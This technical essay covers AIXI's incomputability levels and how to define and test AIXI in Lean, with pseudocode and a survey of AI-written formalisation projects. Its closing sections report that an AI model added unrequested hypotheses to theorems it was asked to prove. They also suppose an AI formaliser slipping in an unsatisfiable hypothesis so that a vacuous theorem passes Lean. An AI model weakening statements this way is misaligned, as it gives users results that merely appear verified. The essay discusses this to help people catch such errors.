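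The weights $2^{-K(i)}$ add up to less than 1, so $\xi(\epsilon)<1$. The extension theorem for semimeasures requires $\xi(\epsilon)=1$, but we can redefine $\xi(\epsilon)$ as 1. This assigns the missing probability to interactions that stop before the first percept. That probability is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

One can also define $\xi$ as a sum over programs, as in Hutter's equation, instead of over semimeasures. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* gives both forms and notes that they are equal up to a constant factor. Equality up to a constant is enough for theorems about dominance, but not for identifying a single agent. Suppose the reward is either 0 or 1, and one belief gives reward 1 a probability of 0.4 after action L and 0.3 after R, while another reverses these numbers. The two beliefs' probabilities differ by at most a factor of 4/3,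 but L is the best action under the first and R under the second.

A formal text can therefore define a *universal mixture* as any lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure that dominates all the others, and construct one example. Theorems proved for every universal mixture don't depend on these choices.

### Why interleaved strings are not enough

A tempting shortcut is to treat a history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ as an ordinary string, take a lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$ on such strings, and keep only its conditional probabilities for percepts:

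$$\nu'(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\prod_{k=1}^t\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

This gives a chronological semimeasure whenever $\nu$ is positive. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* suggests that the semimeasure need not be lower semicomputable, but says that a clean example seems hard to find.

The halting probability $\Omega$ provides one. It is the probability that a universal machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. A program can approximate $\Omega$ from below but not from above. Let the string L have probability $(1+\Omega)/4$ and R have probability 1/4. Let L0, L1, R0 and R1 each have probability 1/8, and let each further symbol halve the probability. This is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that loses some probability between the action L and the percept. The probability of percept 0 after L is

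$$\nu'(0\,\|\,\text{L})=\frac{1/8}{(1+\Omega)/4}=\frac{1}{2+2\Omega}.$$

Approximating this number from below would approximate $\Omega$ from above, which is impossible. So $\nu'$ is not in AIXI's class.

The opposite conversion, with uniformly random actions, does preserve lower semicomputability. But applying a ready-made universal semimeasure to interleaved strings and conditioning on the actions gives the belief of joint AIXI, not that of AIXI, and joint AIXI can fail to predict copied actions.

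Leike and Hutter say that the mixture is no longer lower semicomputable for the smaller class of environments whose next-percept probabilities are lower semicomputable. This is true of the mixture's next-percept probabilities, but its sequence probabilities are still lower semicomputable, and the upper bounds that follow require only that.

### Levels of incomputability

The *arithmetical hierarchy* classifies problems by how many alternating quantifiers it takes to state them. A set of natural numbers is $\Sigma_n$ if membership has the form "there is a $k_1$ such that for all $k_2$ there is a $k_3$ …", with $n$ alternating quantifiers in front of a condition that a program can check. It is $\Pi_n$ if the quantifiers start with "for all", and $\Delta_n$ if it has both forms. Halting is $\Sigma_1$, because a program halts if there is a number of steps after which it stops. Halting on every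 input is $\Pi_2$, because for every input there must be such a number.

The $\Delta_1$ sets are the ones a program can decide. The $\Delta_2$ sets are *limit computable*, which means a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though we may not know when they have settled. Equivalently, a program with an oracle for the halting problem can decide them. Each higher level needs an oracle for the halting problem of the machines one level below. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be limit computable, since this is the highest level an ordinary machine can approach.

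Leike and Hutter's definition for real-valued functions is too strict for a proof assistant to use as written. They call $f$ $\Delta_n$-computable if the set of pairs $(x,q)$ with $f(x)>q$ is $\Delta_n$. Let $f(p)=2^{-T}$ if program $p$ halts after $T$ steps, and 0 if it never halts. Running $p$ for $k$ steps gives $f(p)$ to within $2^{-k}$, so $f$ is computable in the usual sense. But $f$ is not $\Delta_1$-computable under their definition, because deciding whether $f(p)>0$ would solve the halting problem. A formal definition should require only that a machine with the right oracle can compute $f$ to any desired accuracy. Leike and Hutter mention in a footnote that their results also hold for a slightly different definition.

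The table gives their upper bounds, including those from the 2015 version of the paper. "Near-optimal" means within a fixed $\varepsilon>0$ of the best value.

| Agent | Optimal | Near-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which never stops | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| AIXI with the recursive value $V$ | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
| AIXI with the iterative value $W$, finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$ | $\Delta_2$ |
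| AIXI with the iterative value $W$, discounted | $\Delta_4$ | $\Delta_3$ |

The first row also requires a computable discount function. For $W$, there may be no policy that is optimal, or even near-optimal, at every history. The bounds for $W$ therefore apply to policies that take a best or nearly best action at each history.

The finite-lifetime bounds describe a function that takes the lifetime $m$ as input. Leike and Hutter point out that for any fixed $m$, only finitely many decisions matter, so a program can store an optimal policy as a table. A formal theorem that finite-lifetime AIXI is incomputable must therefore quantify over $m$, because the claim is false for any fixed $m$.

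### Why the recursive value saves a level

Let $f(m)$ be the best expected discounted reward up to cycle $m$, multiplied by $\nu(h)$, the environment's probability for the percepts in the history $h$. The multiplication removes the division from the conditional probabilities. For $V$, the argument has three steps:

1. For each $m$, $f(m)$ combines finitely many lower semicomputable terms using sums, products and maxima. All the terms are nonnegative, so $f(m)$ is lower semicomputable too.
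2. Rewards are nonnegative, so $f(m)$ never decreases as $m$ grows. Its limit exceeds $q$ exactly when there are an $m$ and a stage $k$ at which the guess for $f(m)$ exceeds $q$. Two "there is" quantifiers in a row count as one, so the limit is also lower semicomputable.
3. Dividing the limit by $\nu(h)\,\Gamma_t$, which is also lower semicomputable, gives the best value. A machine with a halting oracle can compute both numbers to any accuracy, so the value is limit computable.

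For $W$, step 2 fails because $f(m)$ can decrease when the environment stops late. The limit is below $q$ only if there are a number $r < q$ and an $m_0$ such that every guess for $f(m)$ is below $r$ for all $m > m_0$. This statement has two alternating quantifiers, so computing the limit requires an oracle one level higher.

A halting oracle can compute the best value up to any cycle $m$. For $V$, the remaining error is at most $\Gamma_{m+1}/\Gamma_t$, but $W$ has no such bound. $V$ is therefore limit computable even if some of the bounded rewards are negative, although Leike and Hutter assume nonnegative rewards.

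This extra level is unavoidable for some universal mixtures. Leike and Hutter construct one that behaves like an ordinary $\xi$ until the observations specify a program $p$. The agent then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In a test environment, the safe action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The risky action gives a reward of 1 in each cycle, but each new percept arrives only after $p$ has halted on the next input. Under $W$, the risky action is worth 1 in the test environment if $p$ halts on every input, and 0 otherwise.

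At this point the test environment has 80% of the weight. The wrong action therefore lowers the value by at least $0.8\cdot\tfrac12-0.2=0.2$, so a policy within 1/9 of the best must choose correctly. Its choice shows whether $p$ halts on every input, which is not limit computable. Under $V$, rewards received before a stop still count, so the agent doesn't need to know whether $p$ eventually fails.

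Leaving out the programs that eventually stop producing output would also raise the level. For sequence prediction, Leike and Hutter prove that the mixture without those programs is not limit computable for some reference machines. Solomonoff normalisation also removes the lost probability but remains limit computable.

### Why ties cost a level

Suppose a program computes successive estimates of the values of two actions, and both sequences converge to 0.5. The action with the higher estimate may change infinitely often, so the program's choice may never settle. If one action is strictly better, its estimate eventually stays higher. Confirming that the values are exactly equal takes one more level, which is why optimal policies are one level higher than the value they maximise.

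A near-optimal agent computes each value accurately enough and takes the action with the highest estimate, so it doesn't need to detect ties. Leike and Hutter note that $\varepsilon$ can shrink over time at any computable rate without raising the level, so the shrinking tolerance that repairs their construction doesn't raise it either.

They also construct an environment where detecting ties is hard, even with the recursive value. Coin tosses first select a program $p$. Action $\beta$ then gives a reward of 1 forever. Under hypothesis $i$, action $\alpha$ does the same if $p$ halts on input $i$, and otherwise ends the interaction. With weights $2^{-i}$ on the hypotheses $i=1,2,\ldots$, $\alpha$ is worth 1 if $p$ halts on every input, and $1-2^{-10}$ if $p$ fails to halt only on input 10. An agent that prefers $\alpha$ in ties takes it exactly when $p$ halts on every input.

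This environment isn't a universal mixture, so the result doesn't apply to AIXI directly. Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI isn't limit computable. For an optimal AIXI with the recursive value, however, the strongest lower bound in their tables is that some mixtures make it at least as hard as the halting problem, and the halting problem is limit computable. The bound for $W$ supports the abstract's claim, but only for particular mixtures.

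### Why no AIXI is computable

A weaker result holds for every universal mixture and every way of breaking ties. Leike and Hutter prove that no optimal policy for $\xi$ is computable, assuming $\Gamma_t>0$ for all $t$. The proof uses an environment that rewards the agent for not behaving like AIXI. For $V$, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose a computable policy $\pi$ is optimal for $\xi$ at every history. Let $\mu$ be the environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and reward 1 in every cycle from the first deviation onwards. Since $\pi$ is computable, so is $\mu$. It is therefore on the list, and $\xi\ge w\mu$ for some $w>0$.
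2. Let $\pi$ act in $\mu$, so that it only ever receives zeros. Let $x_t$ be the probability that $\xi$ gives to the zeros before cycle $t$. It never increases, and it is always at least $w$, so it has a limit $x\ge w$. After $t-1$ zeros, $\xi$ gives a probability of at least $x/x_t$ to the zeros continuing up to any later time. The value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is therefore at most $1-x/x_t$, which tends to 0.
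3. Deviating in cycle $t$ earns the maximum value of 1 in $\mu$. By dominance, its value under $\xi$ is at least $w/x_t$, which is at least $w$.
4. For large enough $t$, $1-x/x_t$ is less than $w$. Deviating is then better than following $\pi$, so $\pi$ is not optimal, which is a contradiction.

For step 2, Leike and Hutter cite a general theorem that AIXI learns the value of its own policy. Here $\mu$ is deterministic, so the bound $1-x/x_t$ is enough, and this makes the theorem much easier to formalise.

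### When the value itself is lower semicomputable

Wyeth and Hutter prove a stronger result for the value at the start, before there is any history to condition on. If a utility function on infinite histories is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, then the best Choquet value is lower semicomputable for every environment in AIXI's class. The result covers the unnormalised recursive value if the possible rewards include 0 and are never negative. Dividing by $\Gamma_1$ preserves lower semicomputability if $\Gamma_1$ is computable, but not in general.

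Negative rewards can reverse the direction of approximation. If every reward is $-1$, the recursive value is minus the expected discount weight of the cycles the agent reaches. A program can approximate that weight from below, so it can approximate the value from above. The result also fails in many cases when we condition on a history, because conditioning divides by a probability. Near-optimal AIXI has to act after every history, so the theorem doesn't lower its computability level.

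### What proof assistants already contain

The HOL4 development by Catt and Norrish contains several facts needed for the weights $2^{-K}$, including the invariance theorem (changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant) and a proof that $K$ isn't computable. Catt lists Solomonoff's distribution and the arithmetical hierarchy among the topics still to formalise.

Lean now has more of this theory. Milovanov's *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (2026) announced a library in February that began with plain complexity, which doesn't require programs to be self-delimiting. By June, the library also had lower semicomputable semimeasures, universal semimeasures, and lemmas on mixtures and dominance, according to *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* on Reservoir, Lean's package registry. Many of these results use extended nonnegative real numbers, for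 which every infinite sum has a value, possibly infinity. This avoids Lean's convention that a divergent sum of real numbers is 0.

Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) gives November 15 as the date of the latest release. Reservoir's *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* now includes Solomonoff induction and the prediction of selected bits, the problem behind joint AIXI's failure. The project has also found errors in published proofs, including a counterexample to a lemma in one of Milovanov's own papers.

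The listed contents don't mention actions, policies or interactive environments. A formaliser would have to add the type of chronological semimeasures, the corrected list with its maximum over actions, and proofs that the mixture is lower semicomputable and dominates every environment. The results on policies would also need a definition of the hierarchy's levels for real-valued functions.

Lean's keyword `noncomputable` is no substitute for this, because it means that Lean can't generate executable code for a definition, not that the defined function is incomputable in the mathematical sense. Lean requires the keyword even for a function that halves a real number, because Mathlib's division of real numbers has no executable code. Conversely, one can define the undecidable property "program $p$ halts" without the keyword, because Lean generates no code for propositions. Lean would require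 the keyword for both $V$ and $W$, although they can be a level apart.

Stating a level requires a mathematical definition of computation, such as the partial recursive functions in Mathlib on which Milovanov's library builds. The theorem that no AIXI is computable would then mean that no optimal policy for $\xi$ satisfies Mathlib's predicate `Computable`.

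## A complete formal definition, and how to check that it is the right one

Stating in Lean that no AIXI is computable requires a Lean definition of AIXI. Web and arXiv searches in early December 2026 found no public definition of AIXI or its value function in any proof assistant. One may still exist, because the searches did not directly cover Lean's package registry Reservoir, Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, GitHub or the Lean chat archive. One place to look is Mettapedia, which zariuq's *AI-assisted formal mathematics projects* describes as a broad Lean library.

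The closest known work is the library on Reservoir that contains Solomonoff induction but lists no agents or rewards. Other Lean projects cover parts of reinforcement learning. *TorchLean* (2026) defines returns, Bellman operators and Markov decision processes, and Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* proves that several learning algorithms converge.

The Lean project behind *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) covers oracle machines. Its open tasks include the relativised limit lemma, which generalises the fact that limit computable means computable with a halting oracle. AIXI's levels of incomputability depend on this lemma.

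AIXI Labs, a safety organisation started in 2026 to study AIXI, lists in its announcement the open question of how an ideal predictor should turn the universal distribution into a probability measure. A formal definition also has to settle or avoid this question. The announcement mentions no proof-assistant project.

### The definition in Lean-style pseudocode

The pseudocode below defines an AIXI policy for finitely many actions and percepts. It leaves out some things Lean would require, such as the keyword `noncomputable`, codes for actions and percepts, and the arguments `γ` (the discount) and `r` (the reward function) where they stay fixed. An asterisk marks each line where another choice was possible.

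```lean
variable {A E : Type} [Fintype A] [Nonempty A] [Fintype E]   -- 1 *
variable (r : E → ℝ)                                         -- 2 *

abbrev History := List (A × E)                               -- 3
abbrev Policy  := History → A                                -- 4 *

structure Environment where
  prob   : History → A → E → ℝ                               -- 5 *
  nonneg : ∀ h a e, 0 ≤ prob h a e                           -- 6
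  mass   : ∀ h a, ∑ e, prob h a e ≤ 1                        -- 7 *

structure Discount where
  w        : ℕ → ℝ                                           -- 8 *
  nonneg   : ∀ t, 0 ≤ w t                                    -- 9
  summable : Summable w                                      -- 10 *

def tail (t : ℕ) : ℝ := ∑' k, γ.w (t + k)                    -- 11

def expReward ν π : ℕ → History → ℝ
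  | 0,     h => ∑ e, ν.prob h (π h) e * r e                  -- 12 *
  | k + 1, h => ∑ e, ν.prob h (π h) e *
                  expReward ν π k ((π h, e) :: h)            -- 13

def V ν π h : ℝ :=
  (∑' k, γ.w (h.length + k) * expReward ν π k h)
    / tail h.length                                          -- 14 *

def Vstar ν h : ℝ := ⨆ π, V ν π h                            -- 15 *

def IsOptimal ν π : Prop := ∀ h π', V ν π' h ≤ V ν π h       -- 16 *

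def seq ν : History → ℝ
  | []          => 1                                         -- 17 *
  | (a, e) :: h => seq ν h * ν.prob h a e                    -- 18

def LowerSemi (f : History → ℝ) : Prop :=
  REPred fun (h, i, j) => i < f h * (j + 1)                  -- 19

def IsUniversal ξ : Prop :=
  LowerSemi (seq ξ) ∧                                        -- 20 *
  ∀ ν, LowerSemi (seq ν) →
    ∃ c > 0, ∀ h, c * seq ν h ≤ seq ξ h                      -- 21 *

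def IsAIXI ξ π : Prop := IsUniversal ξ ∧ IsOptimal ξ π       -- 22 *
```

| Line | Meaning | Other choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are finitely many actions and percepts, and at least one action | Real-valued percepts, with integrals in place of sums |
| 2 | Every percept contains a real-valued reward | Only rewards from 0 to 1, which some theorems need |
| 3 | A history is a list of action–percept pairs, newest first | |
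| 4 | A policy gives one action for each history | A distribution over actions |
| 5 | An environment gives the probability of each next percept | Probabilities of whole percept sequences |
| 6 | These probabilities are never negative | |
| 7 | They add up to at most 1, and the rest is the chance of a stop | Exactly 1, with a stop symbol as an extra percept |
| 8 | The weight `w t` belongs to the reward in cycle $t+1$ | Weights on delays |
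| 9 | Weights are never negative | |
| 10 | The weights have a finite sum | A condition on the environments instead |
| 11 | The discount tail is the total weight after $t$ cycles | |
| 12 | The expected reward in the next cycle counts a stop as 0 | Another reward for stopping |
| 13 | To look one cycle further ahead, average over the next percept | |
| 14 | The recursive value is the weighted sum of expected rewards, divided by the tail | The iterative or the Choquet value |
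| 15 | The optimal value is the supremum over all policies | A limit of finite recursions, or the bounded solution of the Bellman equation |
| 16 | An optimal policy is at least as good as any other at every history | Only from the start |
| 17 | The empty history has probability 1 | The total weight of the mixture, which is below 1 |
| 18 | Multiplying one-step probabilities gives the probability of a percept sequence | |
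| 19 | A program can list every fraction $i/(j+1)$ below $f(h)$ | |
| 20 | The sequence probabilities of $\xi$ are lower semicomputable | The one-step probabilities, which gives a smaller class |
| 21 | $\xi$ dominates every environment in the class | One explicit sum with fixed weights |
| 22 | An AIXI policy is optimal for a universal mixture | A fixed order on actions, which picks out one policy |

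Because `IsAIXI` takes $\xi$ as an argument, a theorem can cover every universal mixture or only a particular one.

### What Lean does not check

Lean can check that these lines have the right types and that proofs about them are correct, but not that `V` is what Hutter meant by expected reward. If the definition contains a mistake that still type-checks, Lean will accept correct proofs about the wrong function.

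*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) addresses this problem for a theorem from quantum complexity theory. Language models wrote all the Lean code. The project team and one of the original theorem's authors then read the formal theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's primitives, to look for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses. They also kept a separate copy of the intended formal statement and used a program to check that the proved theorem matched it. This check catches later changes to the statement, but not a mistake in the copy.

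*AIProver* (2026) divides the work similarly. Lean checks the types and ensures that no step is missing, while a separate judge checks whether the formal text is faithful to the original. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, writes that in general no automatic check of faithfulness exists and that human experts have to judge it.

For AIXI, the experts need to read only the lines above and the Mathlib definitions they use, but they can still miss an error in an index. A second method is to prove theorems that should hold if the definition is right. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative's *Tau Ceti*, a Lean library written by AI systems, relies on this method. Its organisers consider AI-written definitions untrustworthy at first, and expect trust to come from theorems later proved using them.

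### Theorems that would test it

Suppose the first $m$ weights are 1, the rest are 0, and the environment never stops. Then, after any possible history of fewer than $m$ cycles, the best actions under `V` should be exactly those that attain the maximum in Hutter's finite formula, with $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$ in place of the sum over programs.

Both conditions are necessary. After an impossible history, all actions tie in Hutter's formula, while the one-step probabilities may still favour one. If the environment can stop, Hutter's formula has the iterative form and can rank the actions differently. A proof of the theorem without the condition on stopping would mean that the definition uses the iterative value by mistake.

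The optimal value, multiplied by the discount tail, should satisfy the Bellman equation at every history. If the definition of `V` used `γ.w k` instead of `γ.w (h.length + k)`, and `tail 0` instead of `tail h.length`, the weights would depend on the delay from the current step instead of the absolute time step. The equation would still hold for geometric weights, because both indexings give the same value. It would fail for weights $1/(t(t+1))$, so the test has to cover general discount functions.

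The definition can be tested in an environment that never stops and always gives a reward of 1, where every policy should have value 1 at every history with some weight remaining. This test catches the misprint in Kim and Lee's appendix that makes $\Gamma_t$ the same number at every time, which checking the Bellman equation does not catch. With weights $2^{-t}$, the misprint would give a value of 1/2 after one cycle.

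*Linearity in the mixture.* If $\xi$ is the mixture of environments $\nu_i$ with weights $w_i$, then for every policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi_\xi(\epsilon)=\sum_iw_i\,V^\pi_{\nu_i}(\epsilon).$$

The mixture has to average the probabilities of whole percept sequences. If it instead averages the one-step probabilities stored in the `Environment` type, the agent never learns.

The two-cycle example with actions L and R shows the difference. Suppose there are two equally weighted environments, one where L always gives reward 1 and one where L always gives 0. The plan "L, then L again if the reward was 1, otherwise R" has a total reward of 2 in the first environment and 0.4 in the second, so its value should be 1.2. With averaged one-step probabilities, L has only an even chance of giving 1 even after it has already given 1, and the plan's value is $\tfrac12(1+0.5)+\tfrac12\cdot0.4=0.95$.

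The equation is false for the optimal value, because no single policy is best in both environments.

Every environment should have a policy that satisfies `IsOptimal`, and some $\xi$ should satisfy `IsUniversal`. If no $\xi$ did, every theorem about AIXI would be vacuously true.

The opposite mistake makes every policy optimal, as when Lean turns a divergent sum over programs into 0. The theorem that no AIXI policy is computable rules this out, because if every policy were optimal, the computable policy that always takes the same action would be optimal too. The theorem needs at least two actions, since with one action the only policy is both computable and optimal. It also needs rewards between 0 and 1, with both 0 and 1 possible, and some weight left at every time.

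In the pay-and-stop example with weights $2^{-t}$, the action that gives reward 1 and ends the interaction should have value 0.5, but the iterative value assigns it 0. This test is worth including because the two definitions look alike. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* describes a line of research that began with this minor technical difference.

The example doesn't distinguish the recursive value from the Choquet value, because 0 is a possible reward. The two differ in the perilous environment with rewards 1 and 2, where the policy that always takes the risk should have value 2/3, not 4/3.

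### When formalising changes a definition or its assumptions

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), Irving announced a Lean proof of a theorem about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides who is right. The theorem is about computations that can query an oracle, a source of random answers. It assumes these computations are *Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in the oracle's answer probabilities changes the result by at most a proportional amount.

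The original paper requires this for every pair of oracles. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* explains that the Lean version fixes one oracle and lets only the other vary. This assumption is weaker, so the formal theorem is slightly stronger. But the Lean proof omits the bounds on memory, and it measures time only by counting queries to the oracle. Someone who knew only that Google DeepMind had verified the theorem in Lean would probably expect it to include the memory bounds.

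Robert Aumann's agreement theorem concerns two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for an event $A$ are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* repository holds the Lean files for a 2026 paper about the theorem and its assumptions. It includes the text that people gave to an automated prover, AxiomProver, the prover's output, and a version that people later cleaned up, so a reader can compare the statement the prover received with the final one.

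The assumptions in Aumann's theorem can also depend on a convention for $0/0$. Suppose there are finitely many states of the world, and let $M$ be the smallest event that is common knowledge. $M$ divides into sets of states that person 1 can't tell apart. On each such set $C$, person 1 gives the event $A$ the same probability $q_1$, so $P(A\cap C)=q_1P(C)$. This holds even if $P(C)=0$, because both sides are then 0. Adding these equations gives $P(A\cap M)=q_1P(M)$, and the same argument for person 2 gives $P(A\cap M)=q_2P(M)$.

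If $P(M)>0$, then $q_1=q_2$. If $P(M)=0$, both probabilities are $0/0$. Lean sets them both to 0, so the theorem holds without further assumptions. Under a convention that lets $0/0$ be any number, the theorem needs the assumption $P(M)>0$.

### Statements written by AI

AI systems now write much of the published Lean code. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive that held 211 finished projects in September 2026. AI wrote the proofs in 102 of them, and people and AI wrote them together in another 39. The archive's AI review service approved most submissions, but it also found formal statements that didn't match the results they were meant to express. Nobody independently measured how accurate the reviews were, so these records don't show how often such mismatches occur, and neither do the other projects discussed here.

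UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* describes how a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 to formalise a paper with eight theorems about rounding numbers. While checking the results, the researcher noticed that the model had added hypotheses to some of the theorems. After about half a working day, the model had proved four theorems as written and one with a slight change. Two more still had extra hypotheses, and one had no proof.

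When the researcher asked the model to remove the hypotheses, it eventually returned a counterexample. The paper had not fully specified *rounding to odd*, one of its rounding rules, and the model had filled in the missing cases incorrectly. The researcher completed the definition and excluded one number format. A second counterexample showed that one theorem did need an extra hypothesis, though a weaker one than the model had added. The formalisation took nearly two working days and more than 5,000 lines of Lean. One paper isn't enough to estimate a general error rate, but here the added hypotheses were signs of gaps in the original definitions.

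Most projects leave the final check of statements to people. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code, and the author checked the main formal definitions and statements. *EconCSLib* (2026) produces documents that help researchers compare a paper's statements with their Lean versions, but the same AI agent writes these documents and the formalisation, so a misunderstanding could appear in both. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative use AI reviewers for Tau Ceti, which people instruct to look for misstatements and for theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their hypotheses.

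A formalisation of AIXI could easily end up with such a theorem. Lean's existing theorem about distributions over infinite histories requires the probabilities of the next percept to sum to exactly 1. An AI system could use this theorem by adding the requirement as a hypothesis, and could cite Kim and Lee, whose environments always return a full probability distribution. Lean would accept the resulting theorem about AIXI.

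But if there are at least two percepts, no universal mixture satisfies the hypothesis, so the theorem would apply to no agent. A lower semicomputable mixture whose probabilities always added up to 1 would be computable, and no computable measure dominates all the others. Requiring a proof that some $\xi$ satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses would reveal the mistake.
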